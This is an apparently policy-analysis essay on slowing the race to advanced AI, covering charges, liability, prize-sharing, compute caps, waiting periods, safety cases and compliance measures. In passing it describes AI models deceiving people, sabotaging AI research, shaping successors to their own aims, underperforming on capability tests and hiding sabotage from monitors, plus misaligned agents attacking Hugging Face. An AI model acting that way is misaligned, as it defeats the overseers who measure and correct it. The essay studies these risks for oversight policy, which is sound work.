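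In 2010, a company completed a cable between New York and Chicago that cut a message's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. It cost an estimated $300 million, and microwave links soon made it obsolete. All this spending did not eliminate the profits that traders were racing for. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of price gaps between two investments that track the American S&P 500 index fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from exploiting a gap hardly changed.

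Ordinary market records leave out the traders who lose these races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) therefore used every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 percent of races, the loser's message had arrived first, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order.

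The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22 percent of trading in these shares. Aquilina and colleagues put the total prize at about £60 million a year in Britain and extrapolate to about $5 billion a year for share trading worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Traders who post offers make up for their losses by giving everyone slightly worse prices. Ending the races would reduce investors' cost of trading immediately by an estimated 17 percent.

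Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed ending races for trading speed with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a tenth of a second, then carry them all out at a single price. A trader who was five microseconds faster would benefit only if the news came in the last five microseconds before an auction, about one time in 20,000. Otherwise, everybody's orders would arrive in time, including the seller's cancellation of the old offer. If the offer still stood, traders would have to outbid one another, so the profit would go to the seller.

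Batch auctions make prices slower to reflect news, because traders must wait for the next auction. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) adds that traders cannot be sure an auction will fill their orders. Europe already has some batch auctions, but they are a poor test of the idea. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding by the European regulator that 99.9 percent of the orders in them followed prices from other markets.

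Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in March 2020. Academic research on the switch supports the case for batch auctions, but Citadel Securities, a trading firm with a stake in the answer, reached the opposite conclusion in the World Federation of Exchanges' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?*

In AI, a large customer could have a similar effect by comparing models only on fixed dates. If a government chose its supplier every January and July, a company that finished a model in March would have no advantage over one that finished in June, so it could spend the spare months on testing. Companies running late would still rush to meet each deadline.

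AI development differs from trading in several ways that limit the comparison. A delay of a tenth of a second in adjusting a share price harms almost no one, but a six-month delay in a useful medicine would harm patients. An exchange also controls when its own trades happen, while an AI company can profit from a new model by using it for research before any customer sees it. That head start may carry over to the next model, whereas winning one trading race gives a trader no lead in the next. Unlike a trading race, an AI race also risks a catastrophe.

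### A charge for going faster

Economists often recommend a charge equal to the harm a decision does to others, so that the decision-maker takes it into account. In the earlier example, three companies have equal chances of winning a $90 billion prize. If one of them sped up, it would add $15 billion to its expected winnings but lose $3 billion from the greater risk of catastrophe, which would also cost its rivals $6 billion.

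If the company had to pay $6 billion for the danger to its rivals, it would still come out $6 billion ahead by speeding up. That charge is too small because it leaves out the $15 billion in expected winnings that the company would gain at its rivals' expense. A charge that also covered this loss would be $21 billion. The company would then lose $9 billion by speeding up, so it would keep its original pace.

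Harm to the public makes the charge larger. If a catastrophe would cost the public $2,000 billion, one percentage point of extra risk costs it $20 billion, and a charge for danger alone would stop the company. But if the company found a way to speed up that added only a tenth as much risk, the danger to everyone else would cost $2.6 billion, and the company would pay that to gain $15 billion from its rivals.

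The public might also benefit from getting the product sooner. The full charge is therefore

others' expected loss from the added danger + rivals' expected loss of the prize − others' gain from earlier arrival

If earlier arrival were worth $5 billion to customers beyond what they paid, the charge in the last example would be $12.6 billion. The company would gain $2.1 billion after counting its own $0.3 billion share of the danger, so it would speed up, and society as a whole would gain the same amount.

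Gan does not propose a charge, but the model of three companies can be used to calculate one. With a charge for each month by which a company brings its arrival forward, the company takes an extra month of delay only if

(fall in total hazard if everyone took the month) ÷ 3 + charge > 0.0025 + 0.025

where the charge is a fraction of the company's expected value. As before, 0.0025 is the cost of waiting and 0.025 is the cost of becoming less likely to win the prize.

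The other two-thirds of the hazard is the danger to the two rivals. A charge for that danger alone would make the companies slow down until another month of delay would lower the total hazard by 0.0275, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 33 percent. A charge of 0.025 that only offset the prize would lower the chance to 12 percent. Both charges together would lower it to about 6 percent, as a common rule would.

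For a company with an expected value of $1 trillion, a charge of $25 billion for each month gained would offset the prize. The further charge for danger to rivals would be about $55 billion a month at full racing speed but less than $2 billion at the pace of a common rule. At that slower pace, nearly all of the total charge would offset the prize. Like Gan's model, these amounts leave out the danger to the public and the benefits of earlier arrival.

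Collecting the charge would be difficult because officials cannot observe how many months a company has gained. They could charge for the computing power used for capability research, but companies might relabel that research as safety work. The charge would also have to cut research sharply to delay arrival by much. In the model, reducing the share of computing power used for research from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival only from 18 months to about 22.

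A government could instead pay companies to take longer. A company would lose a payment for each month it saved, so the incentive would be the same. But taxpayers would bear the cost, and new companies might enter the industry just to collect the money.

### Liability for harm

To set a charge, officials have to estimate the danger in advance. Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so a court only has to value the harm that occurred. A company that expected to pay in full would have good reason to be careful, even if no official understood its technology.

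This reasoning fails when the damages could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a company with assets of $500 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $5 billion, because it can't lose more than its assets. A catastrophe ten times worse would not cost the company any more. Compulsory insurance would make the insurers' money available to pay damages and give insurers a reason to charge careless companies more, but insurers can go bankrupt too.

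*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition already encourages AI companies to prevent many ordinary accidents, since safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it finds that these companies neglect research into catastrophic risks. It suggests treating them as rational actors who believe that whoever wins the race to AGI will decide humanity's fate. The prospect of bankruptcy may not deter a company that believes this.

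Tan calculates how much liability would be needed in the race between two countries. In the earlier example, AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs $10 billion, a catastrophe costs each country $1,000 billion, and the second country gains nothing from AGI. Each country would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than $11 billion. But the two countries together can expect to gain from deployment only if AGI is worth more than $233 billion.

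If the leader must also pay an amount P when its AGI turns out to be unsafe, leading is better than following only when

V > (I + (1 − π)P) / π

where V is the value of AGI, I is the cost of deployment and π is the chance that the AGI is safe. A liability of $500 billion raises the threshold from $11 billion to $67 billion. Raising it to $233 billion takes $2,000 billion, or twice one country's loss. The leader's own loss still cancels out of the choice between leading and following, so the liability has to stand in for the losses of both countries.

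The amount needed would be smaller if it went to the other country as compensation, because that would make following more attractive as well as leading less so. By the same calculation, $1,000 billion would be enough.

Tan acknowledges that no company or state could pay twice the loss from a global catastrophe, and after human extinction nobody would be left to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that the leader hand over a deposit before deployment, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. The leader would forfeit the deposit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed.

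Tan's formula does not reflect how this changes the calculation. It applies the penalty only in the 10 percent of cases where the AGI is unsafe, but a leader that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose its deposit. A $200 billion deposit would therefore deter it as much as a $2,000 billion liability, which makes the proposal more practical than it first appears. However, the proposal would work only as well as the certifier could tell safe AGI from unsafe, and two rival countries would have to agree on who held the money. A leader might also willingly give up the deposit if it expected AGI to bring it dominance over its rival.

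### Sharing the prize

Sharing the gains from AI reduces the reason to race because less depends on who wins. A windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, commits AI developers to give away part of their gains if their AI becomes very profitable. Such a promise costs a company little in expectation while its chance of winning is small, but a winner may later have the power to break it.

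The effect on a race depends heavily on the size of the share. This table applies Tan's formula to the two countries above:

| Other country's share of the gains | Value above which each country would rather lead |
|---|---|
| 0% | $11 billion |
| 10% | $14 billion |
| 25% | $22 billion |
| 40% | $56 billion |
| 47.6% | $233 billion |
| 50% | Never |

A 10 percent share barely changes the decision, because deploying AGI costs so little compared with what a country stands to gain by leading. The right share also depends on unknowns such as how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would do. Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, on the grounds that gains lost to delay can be recovered later, but people who died waiting for a medical treatment could not recover theirs. With an equal split, each country would rather let the other pay for deployment, even if the AGI were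 safe and very valuable.

Sharing the gains with rivals slows a race, but the money may still go to a few rich shareholders. Taxes can spread the gains more widely, though not every tax affects speed. In Gan's model, a tax that took half of all AI profits, both from winning the prize and from ordinary business, would not change a company's speed, because the company would have half as much to gain by winning and half as much to lose in a catastrophe. *Position* recommends a tax on all use of AI, which would probably also do more to spread the gains than to slow the race.

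A tax on the prize alone would slow the companies down. If it took two-thirds of the prize in Gan's main case, the companies would cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50 percent to about 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. If the companies instead split that two-thirds equally, the model implies that the chance would fall further, to between 33 and 49 percent, because each company would keep more of the industry's value and so have more to lose in a catastrophe. A government that spent the money on schools or pensions would therefore reduce the risk somewhat less than if the companies shared it.

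In practice, governments would struggle to tell the prize from ordinary profits. They could tax profits above some very high level at a higher rate, but companies could shift profits to countries with lower taxes. A tax on future windfalls would also make AI companies less attractive to investors, who pay for most of the companies' current spending. That would further slow development, including safe and useful development.

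Governments could also own part of the companies. If a public fund held 30 percent of each company's shares and took no part in decisions, it would work much like a 30 percent tax on profits. The public would share in the gains, but the companies would have the same reasons to race. A fund with enough votes in all of them could also slow the race, and would have reason to, because it would gain nothing when one of its companies beat another and would lose money in any catastrophe. But it might also favor higher prices, and a government that depended on the companies' profits would have less reason to regulate them or listen to its citizens.

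The White House Accord of September 2026 includes no such measures.

### Publishing every finding

Gan considers what would happen if every company published all its findings about AI capabilities at once, so that they all advanced together. Each would then have the same chance of winning the prize whatever it did, so there would be no reward for speed to offset.

Publication would also stop companies from ignoring the danger to their rivals. Suppose extra research would let one company finish three months sooner if it kept the results to itself. In the model, if three companies share the results, each finishes one month sooner, and the research is just as dangerous. The company then saves only a third as much time for the same risk. This gives it the same reason to slow down as a common rule would, so the chance of catastrophe again falls to about 6 percent.

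This result seems to conflict with Burtsev's simulation, in which sharing discoveries sped up the industry even though its companies did less research. The companies in Gan's model cut their research almost to nothing because the model leaves out what they earn from customers along the way. Real companies earn more as their models improve. If that income kept them doing a lot of research, publication could speed up the whole industry.

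Gan notes that publication would fall short of the ideal in practice. A company that could wait three months before publishing would have a three-month head start, which in the model would raise its chance of beating two equally matched rivals from 33 to 38 percent. A company could also publish its minor findings and keep the best ones private, and outsiders could not easily tell a company hiding a discovery from one that had not made it. Even with full publication, a company with more chips could put the findings to use sooner.

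Foreign companies could also read the findings. If they published nothing in return, they would gain on the companies that did, whose government might then want to end the policy. Gan's model leaves this out. It also treats the danger as AI that escapes human control, so it does not count misuse. A published method for making models better at biology could help someone design a virus, and nobody could take it back. Companies could publish safety findings with much less danger, but that would not stop them from competing on capability.

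### Fewer companies, or a public one

Governments could also weaken the race by reducing the number of competitors. In Gan's main case, having two companies instead of three lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. A single company would have the same reasons to slow down as three companies under a common rule, since no rival could take the prize from it and it would bear the industry's entire loss. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances.

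A merger that made AI safer could still leave people with less influence. A company without rivals could charge more for its models and refuse to serve its critics, and people who distrusted it would have no alternative. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a warning that a company with a decisive lead in AGI could turn its economic dominance into political control, and even into a world dictatorship. Fewer companies would also mean fewer outside experts able to recognise a false safety claim. In Gan's model, taking two-thirds of the prize reduces the danger slightly more than removing one of three companies, and customers can still choose among all three.

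In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, limits on resources such as computing power make AGI less dangerous only in markets above the critical size, where companies race at an expected loss. In smaller markets, the limits make AGI more dangerous because they leave companies with fewer resources for safety.

According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. But a regulator would first have to know whether the industry was above or below the critical size. That depends on how likely AGI is to go well, the question experts disagree about most. A government that misjudged this could make AGI more dangerous by either restricting or subsidising chips. Supporting a few chosen companies would also increase their power.

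Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a public project that puts safety ahead of speed could offer a safer way to reach AGI. In their model, it can also lead private companies to be more cautious. UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is pursuing something similar. A public project could also publish safety methods and build models for people whom companies have little reason to serve.

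The project would help only if it stayed cautious when private companies pulled ahead. Politicians who had spent billions on it might want it to catch up, especially if a rival country had its own project. In Gan's model, a fourth company that raced like the other three would push them all to the maximum research share of 95 percent and raise the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent. If the project succeeded, one government would control the most capable AI. Courts and legislatures would need enough access to the project to stop that government from using the AI against its citizens.

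## Limiting the pace by common rules

A government could limit how fast all companies go, instead of changing what they gain by going fast. In Gan's model, the common rule that suits the companies best cuts capability research from 50 percent of their computing power to 0.06 percent, and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 6 percent. The model assumes that officials can recognise and measure capability research. A real rule has to limit something officials can check, and companies will look for ways around it.

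### What the employees asked for

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* asks the American government to support international work on the technical tools and forms of governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signatories write that society may need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. They do not ask for a pause, propose a speed or say when anyone should slow down.

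Their personal comments differ a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the effort can work only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government gets involved.

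Other signatories doubt the whole idea, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. The 1,386 signatures are therefore good evidence that people in the industry want the option to slow down, but weak evidence that they would support any particular rule.

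People also want the time for different purposes. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said after the Hugging Face attack that the industry might have to pace development so that society could "harden" against new capabilities. A rule with only that aim could delay releases without restricting development. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so a rule to prevent such accidents has to cover what companies do internally.

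### Computing power, training runs and capability

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by members of the AI Futures Project, describes four possible rules for American companies. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues regard a pause as a stopgap until the government has something better.

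Their next option is to divide each company's computing power by purpose. At least 70 percent might go to customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. A company could try to pass off capability research as safety research, so Lifland and colleagues would require it to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors would then not have to judge what counts as safety research, because a company that used that share for capability research would be giving the results to its rivals.

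The customers' share would be harder to police. A company could sell cheap access to a friendly start-up that did AI research, or train its next model on what customers typed into the current one. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company regularly disclose how it uses its computing power and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. Their sample disclosure includes the share of customer traffic that the company trains on. In the example, the company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 percent.

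Moving computing power to customers also partly answers the objection that pacing would deprive people of the benefits of AI. They would get more use out of existing AI systems while they waited longer for better ones. Gan adds that this does not prove customers would be better off overall, because the model does not include prices or demand.

A government could instead cap the size of a single training run. Thousands of chips running together for months are fairly easy to detect, but each year companies need only about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same capability, so a fixed cap would restrict them less and less. It also wouldn't limit smaller experiments, which have used most of the research computing power, at least at OpenAI.

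A cap on capability would address the danger more directly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. But inspectors cannot test a model before it exists, so they would have to predict its abilities from smaller models or interrupt its training to test it. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably including some private tests, and use the scores to tighten or loosen the limits on computing power. A single misleading score would then do less damage than it would under a strict cap.

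### Keeping new models out of AI research

A rule could also limit how companies use AI to develop more AI. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting a company use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after the model finishes training. This would slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next. It would also delay when a model became capable enough to sabotage that research or to shape its successor to serve its own aims.

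Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. It also cites a November 2026 METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

The length of the wait limits how many generations of models can be built in a year. If each new model depends on help from the one before, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations, and a 60-day wait allows six. A 14-day wait allows 26, far more than any company now produces. Anthropic's rule would therefore do little to slow the company's current rate of progress, though Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

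A waiting period has the advantage of restricting companies only slightly when progress is slow. If a company takes a year to develop each model, losing the newest model's help for two or three months is a modest handicap, and older models can do much of the work in the meantime. If each generation took only a week, the same wait would become a severe limit, so the government would not need to predict when development would speed up.

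Companies could get around the rule in several ways. They could release a stream of small updates and claim that each was still the old model, or train an old model to imitate the new one. According to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), Amodei would allow narrow exceptions for safety and alignment testing. A company might stretch those exceptions. An engineer might also ask the new model to fix a billing program and then a training program, and auditors would need to tell the two kinds of request apart among millions.

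### Limiting the risk itself

Computing power and waiting periods are only proxies for danger. The last of Lifland and colleagues' options would cap each company's estimated risk. Each company would submit a safety case, a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system or training run is acceptably safe. Independent assessors would estimate the risk, and a company that exceeded the limit would have to stop or take more precautions.

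Lifland and colleagues think this would be the best rule if a government could carry it out well. A company with a strong safety case could go ahead, so people would not lose the benefits of safe systems. Companies would also have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient, since everyone's estimated risk would fall.

As an example, Lifland and colleagues suggest that each company should incur less than a 1 percent existential risk per month. That sounds strict, but the risk accumulates. If three companies each stayed at the limit for 18 months and their risks were independent, the total would be

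1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 42%

Over 69 months, it would be 88 percent. A government that used a monthly limit would therefore also have to cap the total or keep lowering the limit.

The risk estimates would be the weakest part of the scheme. Published estimates of the risk from AI range from 5 to 75 percent, so a company's choice of assessor might matter more than its precautions. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such subjective judgements leave more room for government incompetence or malice than a limit on computing power does. The AI Futures Project guesses that safety cases would lower the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 percent to about 40 percent, and Gan uses these figures.

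### How much time a limit buys

A limit on computing power has to be severe to delay AI by much. In Gan's model, if companies use x percent of their computing power for capability research, the period before AI surpasses human scientists lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The formula assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, which is why the formula has a square root. Under these assumptions, research that gets a fixed share of computing power doubles in speed every year.

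When x is 50, the formula gives 18 months. If companies halve their research share to 25 percent, research slows to 71 percent of its former speed. The right-hand side becomes 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59, and 2^(T/12) reaches that value after 22.1 months. Halving the research share therefore delays arrival by only about four months.

Growth in computing power offsets most of the cut. If the number of chips stayed at its starting level, the period would last 32 months with a 50 percent share and 45 months with a 25 percent share, so the same cut would add 13 months. The square-root relationship between computing power and research speed matters less. Even if research speed rose in full proportion to computing power, halving the share would delay arrival only to 23.4 months, because research would also speed up faster over time.

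We can also solve the formula for x. For 69 months, 2^(69/12) is 53.8, so √(50/x) is 52.8 ÷ 1.83, or 28.9. Then x is 50 ÷ 834, or 0.06 percent, which matches the share Gan reports for the common rule. The table shows the values in between. The months for 10 and 5 percent come from the formula, and the other figures are Gan's.

| Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
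|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 10% | 28 months | 52% |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| 5% | 33 months | 40% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 7.7 percent share is the best the companies could choose together if they refused to accept more than a year's delay. It would still leave a nearly 50 percent chance of catastrophe, because Gan starts from such a dangerous race.

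Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Gan's formula gives a delay of a little under nine months for a cut to 15 percent from 64 percent, the share in Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure. The estimates start from different dates, so they need not agree exactly, but both imply that cutting research by three-quarters would cause a delay of roughly a year.

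Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use that year to set up something more lasting, such as *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for pacing AI by international agreement. In that plan, countries coordinate before any of them seriously regulates its own companies. Lifland and colleagues have since suggested that starting with domestic rules and expanding them may be better, partly because slower American companies would leave less for Chinese ones to copy.

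### Chips that pile up during a pause

A complete pause shares the problem of small cuts, because companies could keep buying chips while they waited. Suppose they stop capability research for the first 12 months of Gan's period and then return to 50 percent. They restart with four times as many chips, so research goes twice as fast as it would have a year earlier. They then need 11 more months instead of 18, and arrive in month 23. A year's pause therefore delays arrival by about five months, only slightly longer than halving research throughout would.

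Safety researchers would still gain from the pause, because they could work for a year on systems that were not changing. But they would then face faster progress than if nobody had paused, just when the systems were becoming most dangerous. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI and later resume in a worse position. Leicht prefers pacing, which could slow development when institutions are struggling and speed it up when they are coping.

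Gan's figure of 40 percent for safety cases leaves out this surge because Gan models the safety-case rule as a 12-month pause during which the number of chips also stops growing. If chips kept accumulating, the same pause would presumably reduce the danger by less.

A government could prevent the surge by limiting the amount of computing power companies use for research, rather than the share. If companies could never use more than they did at the start of the period, the period would last 32 months, and new chips would have to go to customers or safety research. This would delay arrival by 14 months without requiring any company to cut its existing research. Investors might pay for fewer chips if companies could not use them for research, which would shrink the surge but leave less computing power for customers.

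### Amodei's plan and the case against it

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. He came to this view because AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

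Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he expects researchers could greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two. This is a reason to slow down now but not to stop permanently, since researchers would eventually run out of things to learn from the models they had.

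His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Companies would give embedded evaluators continuing access to their work, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

An agreement among companies to delay new products could break competition law, which restricts deals between rivals, because it could look like a cartel. A writer in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about these laws already discourages AI companies from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Gan notes that American guidance lets officials weigh the benefits of some research ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition. An agreement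 about the pace of research might qualify, though one about prices probably would not. A limit set by law would avoid most of this problem, because companies would be obeying a statute rather than making a deal with one another.

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, objects that the law would protect companies like Anthropic, since new competitors could not afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

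How much a rule protects the leaders depends on what it limits. Suppose one company has a million chips and another has 250,000. If each may use 10 percent for research, the leader keeps its four-to-one advantage. If neither may use more than 25,000 for research, both can do the same amount. A cap on capability would stop the leader first and let the other catch up. Safety reports and audits cost a small company more in proportion to its size, but a government could require them only from developers of the most capable models.

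Amodei now asks for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes five principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally. Government bodies or licensed independent organisations would test the models. Embedded evaluators would work inside companies. A waiting period would limit how quickly a model could help to build its successor. Authorities could stop the training or use of highly capable models that did not meet safety standards.

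He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. Others think he asks for too little. Responding to the September essay, Representative Ro Khanna called for a halt to self-improving AI and for both civil and criminal liability, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

### Preparing before slowing down

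Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, want the government to prepare now and decide later whether to slow down. They break the employees' argument into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. They take all three seriously but think the evidence is uncertain. They cite a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, but a shortage of computing power or good ideas could still keep progress at its current rate.

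They therefore favour what they call low-regret policies, which would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small. Requiring companies to disclose how they use their computing power seems to fit. If AI research never accelerated, the disclosures would have taken up some auditors' time, whereas a year's pause would have delayed new medicines without any benefit. Amodei wants to slow down, but he also feels the harm of delay. He expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

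Preparation alone would not slow anyone, and a government that waited for clear proof of danger might act too late. Lifland and colleagues think the American government could already impose a limit with little preparation, but that more preparation would make the limit cheaper and more effective. The two groups differ mainly on how much evidence a government should need before it uses the tools. Both could support building the means to measure capability and audit computing power, which nearly every rule above requires.

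### What governments and companies have agreed

None of the main agreements or laws so far sets a pace for AI development. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, has four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns. The accord does not require the companies to publish what the auditors find.

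Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves every company free to choose how much capability research it does. The signatories suggest that turning the four layers into law may make sense. Doing so would make the audits compulsory, but companies would still have as much to gain from speed.

The audits could still make AI safer, though in Gan's model companies respond by speeding up. If the audits made safety research 25 percent more productive and companies kept using half their computing power for capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But each company would raise the share it uses for capability research to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent.

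Existing laws also concentrate on safety work. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Which models these duties cover depends partly on the computing power used to train them, but a company that meets the duties may train a larger model at any time. Such laws can delay a model that is not ready, but they do not slow a company that can do the required work quickly.

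American law could change soon, as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but doubts that a law can require risk reports that companies could not easily game. The post notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own.

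## Checking compliance among companies and between states

Companies are more likely to keep to a pace limit if they would soon notice a rival breaking it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Governments also need to check on each other, and no higher authority can inspect them.

### What an outsider has to see

An inspector checking a limit on research computing power would need to know how many chips a company had and what it used them for. Otherwise the company could use the permitted 10 percent of its declared chips for research and run thousands of undeclared chips somewhere else. The inspector would also have to test unreleased models, because better algorithms can make a model more capable without extra chips.

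To enforce a waiting period, the inspector would need a record of which models did the research. Knowing how much of the research AI does would also let the inspector tell whether an old limit still worked. If AI researchers became twice as productive, the same computing power would produce faster progress.

Strict limits are harder to check than loose ones because a small amount of cheating matters more. Suppose a company has a million chips. The common rule in Gan's model would let it use about 600 of them for capability research. If it secretly used another 5,000, Gan's formula implies it would reach the end of the period in month 50 instead of month 69. Under a 25 percent limit, the same 5,000 chips would get it there only about four days sooner.

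### Measures of automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how well people are supervising it. The table groups the measures by what they would reveal and adds a way a company could game each group.

| Measure | What it would reveal | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks, for models alone and compared with people and mixed teams | What unreleased models can do | Train models on the tests, or report only some results |
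| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast algorithms are improving | Leave its best methods out of the models it measures |
| Division of computing power among activities | How much goes to research | Label capability research as safety work |
| Number of researchers, and computing power as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | Move staff or chips to a partner company |
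| Staff surveys and time tracking | How much AI helps, and how long people spend checking it | Let staff know which answers managers want |
| AI's part in major decisions, and lists of what it may do without approval | How much control people have handed over | Have a person approve whatever the AI proposes |
| Defects in AI's work, and attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether supervision is keeping up | Look less hard for problems |
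| Planted sabotage and misalignment tests | Whether monitors would catch a misbehaving model, and how likely one is to misbehave | Choose easy tests |

The share of planted sabotage attempts that a company's monitors catch helps to estimate how many real ones they missed. Suppose a company finds nine real attempts by its models to sabotage research. If its monitors catch 90 percent of planted attempts, there were probably about ten real ones; if they catch only 20 percent, there were probably about 45. This estimate assumes that real sabotage is as easy to spot as the planted kind, but a model acting on its own may hide its work better than one following instructions. Chan and colleagues also warn that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, which could make results misleading even at an honest company.

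Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets and show how fast automation was spreading, but not which company had broken a limit.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the measures have no thresholds for action, and that defect counts show a problem only after it has happened. A pace limit would set a threshold for computing power. But there is no rule for how many defects are too many, or for how much less time people can spend checking AI's work before they stop understanding it.

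Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for data that would show whether the loop is close to sustaining itself. They want the computing power used for models trained since 2024, a breakdown of research staff, and spending on experiments and on running AI researchers. They also want to know what share of technical advances AI produced. Outsiders could use the spending figures to work out how fast research effort is growing, by averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of the budget.

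For example, a company might spend 30 percent of its research budget on staff, 50 percent on experiments and 20 percent on running AI researchers. If these inputs grow by factors of two, three and ten in a year, research effort grows by a factor of

2^0.3 × 3^0.5 × 10^0.2 = 3.4

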